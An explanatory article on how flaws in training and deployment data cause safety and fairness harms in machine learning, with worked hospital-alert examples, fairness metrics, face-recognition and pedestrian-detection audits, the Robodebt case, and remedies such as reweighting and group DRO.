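# How training data and live data create safety and fairness risks in machine learning systems

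## How learning from data differs from programming rules

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out how to behave from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to flag patients at risk, and developers use it to build the large language models behind chatbots. The process produces a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as the probability of a heart attack. The examples are called training data, and each one usually has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Once a system is in use, it also takes in deployment data, such as new patients' records, documents it retrieves, outcomes that staff write down, and users' reactions.

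A model learns its behaviour from examples, so faults in the examples become faults in the behaviour. Hospital records may leave out whole groups of patients, labels may record something other than what the hospital cares about, and outsiders may plant bad examples. A model can also start making errors long after a successful launch, with no change to its code, because the patients or instruments have changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that because models "learn their decision logic from data", anyone who tampers with the examples can change how the system decides.

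### One hospital alert, built twice

Suppose a hospital wants software to warn nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. A programmer could write a rule that triggers a warning if the patient's temperature is above 38.5 °C and their pulse is above 110. Because this rule fully determines when the alert goes off, a doctor can read it, object that some very sick patients have no fever, and work out what the alert will do for any patient before the hospital starts using it.

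A different team might collect the records of 20,000 past patients, each with temperature, pulse, age and blood results, plus a label for whether the patient went to intensive care within a day. A training algorithm then fits a model to these records. The records make the system a hospital alert, and most of the code would work just as well for predicting loan defaults. The alert's behaviour depends on the model's fitted numbers, which in turn depend on someone's choice of patients, measurements and labels. A doctor who opens the model file may find many thousands of numbers, with no single number that represents fever.

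The two alerts need different tests. For the rule, a tester tries patients just above and just below each threshold and compares the results with the written specification. The model has no such specification. Sculley, Holt and colleagues write in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where programmers cannot effectively express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. The team therefore tests the model on examples held back from training and counts how often it is right. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) give the example of 1,000 loan records split into 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test. For the alert model, a test like this gives an error rate, which guarantees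 nothing about any one patient and applies only to patients who resemble those in the held-back records.

Rules and trained models differ even more in how people repair them. If the rule misses too many cases, the programmer can lower the pulse limit from 110 to 100, which changes the result only for patients with a high temperature and a pulse between those limits. In a trained model, no single number is responsible for a missed patient, so the team has to add records, correct labels, change the inputs or alter the goal of training, and then train again. The new model may catch that patient but miss another whom the old one caught, so the team must repeat all its tests.

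### What training aims at

Write *xᵢ* for the record of patient *i*, *yᵢ* for the label and *f* for the model. A loss function *J* assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how far it falls from the label. Training searches for the *f* that makes the average penalty over the *n* examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/*n*) × [ *J*(*f*(*x₁*), *y₁*) + … + *J*(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*) ]

In the simplest case *J* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the average loss is just the error rate. (Most real systems use smoother penalties that punish confident mistakes more heavily.)

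This formula does not include next month's patients. The hospital assumes that they will resemble past patients, or more exactly that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same framework, distinguishes the distribution of the data available for training from the true distribution, where the model's performance matters. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, which comes in several kinds.

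Averaging loss over all records can favor a model that fails a small group, even when the records are flawless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records come from pregnant patients, and training must choose between two models. Model 1 makes 38 errors among the 950 other patients and 20 among the 50 pregnant ones, a total of 58 and an average loss of 0.058. Model 2 makes 57 and 5 errors, respectively, a total of 62 and an average loss of 0.062. Training selects model 1 because its average loss is lower, even though it fails 40% of pregnant patients and model 2 fails only 10%. Suresh and Guttag, using the same 5% share, point out that even a perfect sample gives a model little data about a small group.

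### Counting who comes to harm

A safety harm is injury, death or other loss caused by a system's wrong or unreliable behaviour, whoever suffers it. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines AI safety as assurance that systems operate reliably without causing unintended harm. A fairness harm is one that falls unequally on groups of people. Suresh and Guttag adopt an existing distinction between allocative harms, in which a system withholds a loan, job or treatment from some groups, and representational harms, in which it stigmatises or stereotypes them. A failure can cause a safety harm, a fairness harm or both. An alert that misses a third of deteriorating patients in every group is unsafe but treats the groups equally, while one that misses mostly women is both unsafe and unfair.

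Measuring unfairness takes some counting. The invented figures below describe an alert's results for two groups of 100 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, alert warned (true positives) | 32 | 16 |
| Deteriorated, no warning (false negatives) | 8 | 4 |
| Stayed stable, alert warned (false positives) | 6 | 8 |
| Stayed stable, no warning (true negatives) | 54 | 72 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome being predicted. Here that outcome is deterioration, which occurred in 40 of 100 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. The true positive rate is the share of patients who deteriorated for whom the alert gave a warning. It was 80% in both groups (32 of 40 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of stable patients for whom the alert gave a warning. It was 10% in both groups (6 of 60 in group A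 and 8 of 80 in group B).

Three common tests of fairness use these counts.

- **Equalised odds** requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. This alert passes. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, asks only for equal true positive rates.
- **Demographic parity** requires that the same share of each group gets a positive decision. The alert warns about 38% of group A and 24% of group B, so it fails.
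- **Predictive parity** requires that a positive prediction is correct equally often in every group. Of 38 warnings in group A, 32 were correct (84%); of 24 in group B, 16 were (67%). It fails this one too.

The failure of predictive parity has nothing to do with carelessness. For base rate *b*, true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F*, the share of warnings that are correct is

*bT* / ( *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F* )

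*T* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1 in both groups, so only *b* can differ, and a lower *b* gives a lower share. When the base rates differ, an alert that catches anyone and raises some false alarms cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

Somebody therefore has to choose which measure to prioritize, and the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On a hospital ward, a missed deterioration can kill, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, so the true positive rate deserves most of the attention. Demographic parity would make little sense there, because the alert would warn about equal shares of both groups even when one group is twice as likely to deteriorate. Suresh and Guttag similarly suggest that decisions independent of group membership may suit hiring, but that in medicine sex and race can matter when interpreting symptoms. People also disagree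 about which errors are worse. The 2021 version of their paper gives the example of predictive policing, where a police force may want to miss few offenders, while the communities under watch may care more about how many innocent people the system flags.

None of these comparisons measures safety. The alert that passes equalised odds still missed 12 patients. Every rate in the table also depends on the labels. If doctors overlooked deterioration more often in group B, the true positive rate for group B would look higher than it is.

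### Changing anything changes everything

The hospital's team will want to keep its model working for years. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, described what that involves in terms of technical debt, software engineers' term for the extra work later that results from moving quickly now. Their best-known rule is that changing anything changes everything. A model mixes its inputs, so if the values of one input shift, the weights and importance of all the others may change when the model updates. Adding or dropping an input, sampling the data in a new way, or changing a learning setting can have the same effect.

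A model can therefore get worse when its input data becomes more accurate. Suppose the ward's thermometers read 0.4 °C too low throughout the years covered by the training data. The model has learned that danger begins at a reading of 37.9 °C, when the patient's true temperature was 38.3 °C. If a technician then recalibrates the thermometers, the model treats patients with a true temperature of 37.9 °C like the earlier patients at 38.3 °C, and false alarms multiply. The hand-written rule, with its limit of 38.5 °C, gets closer to what its author intended. Sculley and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model has fitted itself to a badly calibrated signal and someone upstream silently corrects the signal. They suggest using a frozen copy of each signal until the team has vetted the new version, but acknowledge that frozen copies go stale.

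In ordinary programs, compilers and linkers can trace which pieces of code depend on which others. Comparable tools for data were far less common in 2015. The paper also argues that if data replaces code, engineers should test data as well as code. It draws on the experience of engineers who ran large systems and saw these failures, but it doesn't report how often each one occurs.

The US standards institute NIST covers much of the same ground in Appendix B of its AI Risk Management Framework, which dates from January 2023. (A revised version is in progress, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023).) The appendix lists risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software, and a good part of the list concerns data:

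- The data may not truly or appropriately represent the setting in which people will use the system. The ground truth, meaning the correct answers, may be unavailable or may not exist.
- Harmful bias and other faults in data quality can make a system less trustworthy.
- Systems depend on data for training, and that data is growing in volume and complexity.
- Changes during training, deliberate or accidental, may fundamentally alter performance.
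- Datasets may come loose from their original context, or go stale.
- Pre-trained models, which developers adapt to new tasks, can increase statistical uncertainty and make bias harder to manage.
- AI systems can aggregate more personal data, which raises privacy risks.
- Drift in the data, the model or the underlying concept may call for more frequent maintenance.

NIST adds that developers have difficulty deciding what to test. In the appendix, NIST does not rank these risks or say how often any of them leads to harm.

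*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of how often data problems cause trouble later in a project. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and lending. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Among the 53, 92% reported at least one of what the researchers call data cascades, chains of trouble that start with a data problem and grow as the project goes on, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. Some cascades took two to three years to show.

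The most common trigger, reported by 54.7% of interviewees, was messy physical conditions. Eye-disease models trained on clean images failed in use on images with small specks of dust. Software for spotting traffic offences stopped working when wind or rain moved roadside cameras. In 43.4% of interviews, people traced trouble to developers having to make sense of data from fields they did not know. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and learned that most past attacks were missing from its data only after patrollers disputed the locations. Conflicting incentives between developers and the people who collected data for them came up in 32.1% of interviews, and poor documentation in 20.8%.

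These faults surface late because the interviewees mostly judged their data by the model's overall accuracy, and a dirty lens at a clinic does not lower accuracy on clean test images. The fault appears once deployment data arrives, often after the project has spent its budget for collecting more data. A few teams had learned to add noise to their training images. The percentages rest on what people remembered and chose to tell, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and could not watch anyone at work. The 92% figure therefore cannot be applied to all AI projects, but the results make it unlikely that late-surfacing data faults are rare in this kind of work.

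By 2026 researchers were asking how these problems would appear in agents, AI systems that plan tasks, use other software and keep a memory with little human supervision. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) builds on a review of 60 studies that identified 31 kinds of technical debt in AI. Data debt was the most frequent, appearing in 27 of the studies. The paper describes the form each kind would take among agents. Poor data would become corrupted or incomplete shared memory. Entanglement, in which "changing anything changes everything", would spread across networks of agents that depend on one another. Hidden feedback loops, in which a system's outputs return to it as data, would become loops of agents that reinforce each other.

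In a hospital, for example, one agent might misread a letter and store a false allergy in a shared record, and the prescribing and scheduling agents might both act on it. The system's behaviour would then change without anyone retraining it. The mapping is based on reasoning, and its authors checked it by discussing it until they agreed. They did not measure failures in working agents, so the paper suggests where to look for failures but does not show how often they happen.

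### The smile detector and the hiring model

People often summarize these problems by saying that the data is biased. Suresh and Guttag object that this phrase treats data as a fixed object and hides the process that produced it. The 2019 version of their paper uses a story to show why this matters. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects many more pictures of women and retrains the detector, and it improves. Her co-worker has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also adds many more women to his data, but his model does not improve.

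The detector lacked examples, whereas the hiring model had a bad label. It was learning to predict raters' opinions, which were a proxy for ability and disfavoured women. Suppose the raters approve 60% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women. A model can estimate the 40% rate to within about 10 percentage points from 100 such women, and to within about 1 point from 10,000. The extra data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the raters' prejudice from the labels.

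The 2019 version lists six sources of harm. The 2021 version adds a seventh, learning bias, and replaces the smile detector with a heart-attack model. The table follows the 2021 list.

| Source | How harm arises | Example from the 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data is accurate, but the world it describes leads to a harmful model | Word representations that tie "nurse" to women |
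| Representation bias | The sample has too few cases from part of the population | An image classifier that does worse on pictures from Pakistan or India |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label reflects the real quantity badly, or worse for some groups | Arrests in place of crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | Language tools that mistake a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
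| Learning bias | The objective or training method favours some cases at the expense of others | Smaller models that keep the most frequent features and lose rare ones |
| Evaluation bias | The test data does not represent the people who will meet the system | Face benchmarks with few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its intended purpose | Reoffending scores that help set the length of a sentence |

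The list is useful mainly for choosing a remedy. Suresh and Guttag describe data collection as a chain of functions, in which one samples people from the population and others convert their real traits and outcomes into recorded ones. Collecting more data changes only the sampling, so it helps when the wrong people are in the sample but does little when their traits or outcomes are recorded badly. To fix measurement bias, the team needs better labels. Aggregation bias may require a model that treats the groups differently, so a method that makes predictions ignore group membership will probably not help.

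The story of the two engineers is an illustration, which the 2019 version calls a toy scenario, and real systems are seldom so tidy. The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges, and it gives no checklist of cures because one would suggest that a complete set exists. The list of categories also has gaps on safety. It puts populations that change over time under representation bias, together with samples that were wrong from the start, though the two call for different precautions. None of the seven sources covers outsiders who deliberately add harmful examples to the data.

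### Rules can harm through data too

Rules that hospitals and governments can read can also cause harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which set out to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme did not learn from examples. The public inquiry into it, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described "a system of business rules" that stayed in place until people changed them.

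The trouble was in how the rules treated data. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that the system compared fortnightly benefit payments with annual income figures from the tax office. To make the two comparable, it spread each person's income evenly over the year. It then used any gap between that average and the income people had reported as the basis for a debt, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The averaging rule would therefore produce a false figure of A$13,000 in undeclared income for a period when the person earned nothing, even though both records were correct.

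Bad data handling is not unique to machine learning, but learned models depend on data in more ways than fixed rules do. In Robodebt, data was only the input to a rule that people had already fixed. In a learned model, training data also sets the rule that is then applied to deployment data. A hospital could record every new reading on its wards perfectly and still get bad warnings because the model was trained on faulty records from ten years ago. Retraining can also change the rule without anyone deciding what the new rule should be.

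Faults are also harder to find in a large trained model than in programmed rules. Robodebt's error was a single division, and anyone who saw it could work out that it would wrong people whose income was uneven. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government bodies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, which would have been enough to expose income averaging. With a large trained model, the same experts would also need the training data and many test cases, and the inquiry warned that more complex systems would make it harder to understand where and how a failure arose.

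How easily people can understand a system depends partly on its size. Training can produce a tiny model, perhaps "warn if temperature is above 38.1 and pulse above 104", which a doctor can read as easily as a programmer's rule. Hand-written software can grow too large for anyone to understand. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code that nobody had removed. But even with the tiny model, the doctor cannot find the reason for the 104 threshold by reading it. The threshold is only as good as the patients, measurements and labels it came from, so she has to examine those to judge it.

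A readable rule also does not protect anyone by itself. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

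## People and situations missing from the training data

The smile detector that missed women's smiles had too few training examples. Many other systems have too few examples of some of the people they serve or situations they encounter. For example, a hospital may have few records of pregnant patients, and a driving system may have few pictures of someone lying in the road.

### Why fewer examples mean more errors

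If a hospital draws 20,000 patient records at random and 5% of its patients belong to a small group, the sample holds about 19,000 records from the large group and 1,000 from the small one. When a model estimates a rate *p* from *n* records, its typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 30% of each group deteriorates, the typical error is 0.3 percentage points for the large group and 1.4 for the small one. A real model estimates many such rates at once, for combinations of age, pulse and blood results, and some combinations occur in only ten of the small group's records, where the typical error is 14 points.

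Nothing is wrong with this sample. A larger random sample would reduce the error for both groups, but the small group's error would still be about 4.4 times the larger group's (the square root of 19).

The average loss adds to the problem, as it did for the pregnant patients. Take a model that errs on 2% of the large group and 20% of the small one:

overall error = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%

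The overall error rate of 2.9% does not show that errors are ten times as common in the small group (20%) as in the large one (2%). Halving the small group's error rate to 10% would lower the overall rate to 2.4%, while cutting the large group's rate from 2% to 1.4% would lower it to 2.3%. A team trying to improve the overall figure may therefore do best by improving results for the people it already serves well.

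Test sets can also contain too few cases from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random test set of 1,000 cases contains about 50 from that group. Ten errors among those 50 give an observed error rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 31%. Suresh and Guttag recommend reporting results by group, with confidence intervals.

### Who and what goes missing

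Training data can leave out people who are hard to reach. Data from smartphone apps, for example, can leave out older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Other people are missing because they never had the test that would have included them. Suresh and Guttag give the example of medical records that cover only patients whom someone considered ill enough to send for further screening. A model trained on those records has no examples of the mild cases it may be used on in a general clinic.

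Dangerous events can be missing because they are rare. Suppose a person lying in the road appears in one in 10,000 scenes recorded by a car's cameras. A random training set of 20,000 scenes would contain two such scenes on average, with about a one in seven chance of containing none. A test set of 5,000 scenes would have about a 61% chance of containing none. Even if the test set included the hazard at its true rate, a detector that missed it every time would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A fleet that used this detector and encountered a million scenes a day would fail to detect about 100 people a day.

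To test for such a hazard, a team has to search for examples deliberately. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people lying in the road, it needs about 300 examples without a single miss. Finding that many in randomly chosen scenes would mean going through about three million scenes.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The finding concerned the software's design, and nobody knows whether more training examples would have saved her. But the company could have learned little about how the software would handle that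 situation from a high average score on ordinary streets.

### When groups follow different patterns

More examples do not help if the model cannot treat the groups differently. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. Suppose complications begin above a reading of 6.5 in group A and above 6.1 in group B, and a model applies one cut-off to everyone. If most of the records come from group A, training puts the cut-off near 6.5, and the model misses patients in group B whose readings fall between the two values. With equal numbers from each group, the cut-off might land at 6.3, and the model would still miss some patients in group B while raising false alarms in group A. Suresh and Guttag suggest methods that fit some of the model's parameters separately for each group.

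Large image models can sometimes learn a separate pattern for each group without being told to, if the image reveals the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to recognise patients' sex, age, race or skin type from medical images, in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the back of the eye to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. When a model can't identify the group, it applies the same blend of the groups' patterns to everyone, and that blend mostly reflects the larger group.

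This counts against a popular fairness method, which removes information about group membership from the model's internal representation. Jones and Glocker prove that when the data a model is used on resembles its training data, such a method cannot remove group information that ordinary training would have used without also losing information useful for prediction. They also cite broad comparisons in which ordinary training beat methods of this kind, and a "levelling down" effect, in which a fairness method makes results worse. The proof does not cover cases where the link between group and outcome is spurious and disappears when the model is in use.

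### ImageNet and *Gender Shades*

ImageNet, a 2009 collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, became a standard set for training and comparing image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or Western Europe, while 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues, which found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries like Pakistan or India.

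Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, divided into four groups by gender and skin tone. The three products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The benchmarks of the time would barely have shown these errors, because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common test sets. On a set like IJB-A, a product that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women would add only 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. Suresh and Guttag think a shortage of training examples was the likely cause of the errors. In a follow-up audit published in 2019, Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had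 released new versions and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Such fast improvement suggests that these faces were not inherently too hard for software to classify.

### Face matching

Face recognition systems used by police and border agencies decide whether two photographs show the same person. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers in 2019. In these pairwise comparisons, false positives (two different people taken for one) were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). The most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors. NIST found no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces in algorithms developed in Asia, which fits the idea that training data matters.

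A face-matching algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes unequal false positives to one group's scores being higher than another's, which can happen when the training images under-represent the higher-scoring group. A single threshold then accepts more pairs of different people from that group, even when every photograph is excellent. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend much more on photography. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody has adjusted for a very tall traveller, can cause them, and more training data addresses these problems only indirectly. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between groups persisted in NIST's results as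 of September 2026.

### The British police tests

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement, tested the software used for these searches (version 5.5 of a Cognitec product), and the government published the results in December 2025.

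NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photographs of 401 people from actors' agencies and the police cadets. The software searched for these people among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The right person was in the database in 3,513 searches, and with no threshold set, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches the person was absent, so any match was false.

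| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 2.7% overall, but 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The exact ratios are unreliable because the rate for white people reflects about one false match, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. The make-up of the database does not explain the gap, because the database was balanced. Under-representation in the training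 data is a plausible cause, but NPL did not examine what Cognitec had trained the software on.

A false match can turn someone already in the database into a suspect. How often that happens to each group also depends on whose faces the police search for. NPL recalculated its results for searches with the same demographic mix as police arrests, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but made up 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. White men account for 69% of the arrests but made up 29% of the people wrongly ranked first.

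The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. That implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on NPL's figures. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a Cognitec manager says the company's later versions have "significantly minimized" the bias.

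The Home Office also points to its safeguards, which require a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check every match. These checks do not always work. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had uploaded blurred images.

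The government has bought a replacement from Idemia that performs much better. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and photographs and reported no errors at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. Gaps between groups appeared only outside that range. At 7727, for example, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

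The perfect score should be read with caution because the volunteers included only 60 Black women. Even if the problem affected up to about 5% of Black women, a test of 60 could plausibly find no false matches. The test photographs were also mostly sharp, whereas police often search with stills from CCTV or doorbell cameras. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test.

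Live facial recognition systems, which scan passers-by against a watchlist, have had mixed results. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. NPL tested one product, Corsight Apollo 4, at three thresholds. The differences between groups were not statistically significant at two thresholds, according to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

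### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

A gap in driving data can cause both a safety harm and a fairness harm. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) had people label the skin tone of pedestrians in BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. Standard detectors scored about five points lower on darker-skinned pedestrians on a measure that combines missed people with false detections. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

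*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was a larger test of eight research detectors on 8,311 street images, with 20,115 labels for age and 3,513 for skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The paper's first version, from 2023, also reported a 7.5-point gap that disadvantaged darker-skinned people, but the later version emphasizes age. The evidence of a gap is therefore stronger for age than for skin tone.

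Children are also smaller and fill fewer pixels, so adding more pictures of children to the training data may close only part of the gap. The figures come from research models working from single images. Cars on the road may use other models, and some add radar or laser sensors, so the figures do not measure the risk from any particular car.

### Collecting, reweighting and training on the worst group

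The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data. A team lists the groups and conditions the system will have to handle, counts the examples and errors for each, collects more examples where errors are high, and reserves some of the new ones for testing. Halving the part of the error that comes from having too few examples takes about four times as many examples.

There are soon too many combinations of people and situations to cover. Three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 24 combinations, so NPL's 401 volunteers average about 17 per combination. Adding five kinds of lighting makes 120 combinations. Some situations, such as children running in front of cars, are too dangerous to record, so developers stage or simulate them. A simulation contains only what someone thought to include. More data also does not correct wrong labels, as the hiring model showed.

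Reweighting gives each existing example a weight of one divided by its group's share of the data. In the hospital's sample, a small-group record gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and a large-group record gets 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05. The two groups then have equal influence on the average loss.

A third method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), trains on whichever group is doing worst. With *n_g* examples in group *g*, it looks for the model *f* that minimises

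max over groups *g* of (1/*n_g*) × [sum of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) over the examples in *g*]

In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss *L_g* for each group on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight *q_g* by exp(*ηL_g*), where *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the sum of *q_g* × *L_g*.

With equal starting weights, losses of 0.02 and 0.20, and *η* = 1, one round moves the weights to about 0.46 and 0.54. The worse group keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer the largest. The method is attractive for safety because, if the mix of groups changes once the model is in use, average error cannot rise above the worst group's error, as long as the error within each group stays the same.

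The choice between the methods is partly a choice about who should bear errors. Suppose training could produce any of three models:

| Model | Large group (95%) | Small group (5%) | Overall error | Groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 20% | **2.9%** | 11% | 20% |
| Q | 4% | 8% | 4.2% | **6%** | 8% |
| R | 7% | 7% | 7.0% | 7% | **7%** |

Ordinary training leads to P, reweighting to Q and group DRO to R. Per 1,000 people, moving from P to Q results in 6 fewer errors in the small group and 19 more in the large group. That may be worthwhile if the small group consists of emergencies and the extra errors are false alarms. Moving from Q to R is hard to defend on almost any view, since it prevents half an error in the small group and adds 28 or 29 in the large group. Group DRO can lead to R when one group is hard to predict for reasons that no training will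 fix, such as blurred images.

Both methods also rely heavily on a small number of records. With the hospital's weights, the 20,000 records carry about as much statistical information as 3,800 equally weighted ones. One mislabelled patient in the small group does as much damage as 19 mislabelled patients in the large group.

Reweighting can lose its effect in large neural networks, because they can fit every training example almost perfectly. When all the losses are near zero, weighting them differently changes little. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that the effect of reweighting faded as training went on. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found that group DRO failed in such networks for a similar reason. When they combined group DRO with limits on how closely the networks fit the training data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

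Datasets often don't record which group each example belongs to. Hospitals may not collect patients' ethnicity, and dashcams don't record it. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a partial solution, which is to train a model once, give extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and train again. Averaged over four tasks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, a method that uses group labels during training. It still needed group labels for a small validation set, and it also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples that the first model got wrong.

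These weights don't help with a hazard that is missing from the data, because there is no example to weight. A developer has to find or stage examples of the hazard, or build the system to slow down or alert a person when an input looks unfamiliar.

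## Labels and measurements that stand for the wrong thing

The hospital in the first example trained its alert on a label recording whether each patient went to intensive care within a day. That label is easy to collect, but it differs from what the nurses want to know. A patient who deteriorated on a night when intensive care had no free bed counts as a negative, and so does one who died on the ward before anyone could arrange a transfer. A model that predicted this label perfectly would give no warning for either patient. Tests on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because those records carry the same label.

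A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters, such as cost for illness, arrests for crime, or user ratings for the quality of an answer. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the target, which is what a system claims to predict, from the proxy and the label. It warns that a model can be accurate, reproducible and formally fair even when it is built around the wrong target. Most labels are proxies to some degree, and the harm they do depends largely on whether they match reality less closely for some people than for others.

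### Equal need, unequal records

Suppose 30% of the patients in each of two groups need extra care. Clinics record that need for 90% of these patients in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because people in group B see a doctor less often. Clinics never record a need that does not exist. The share of patients with a recorded need is then 27% in group A (0.3 × 0.9) and 18% in group B (0.3 × 0.6). If a model fits these records well and can infer the group from postcodes or insurance type, its average score for group B will be two thirds of its average for group A.

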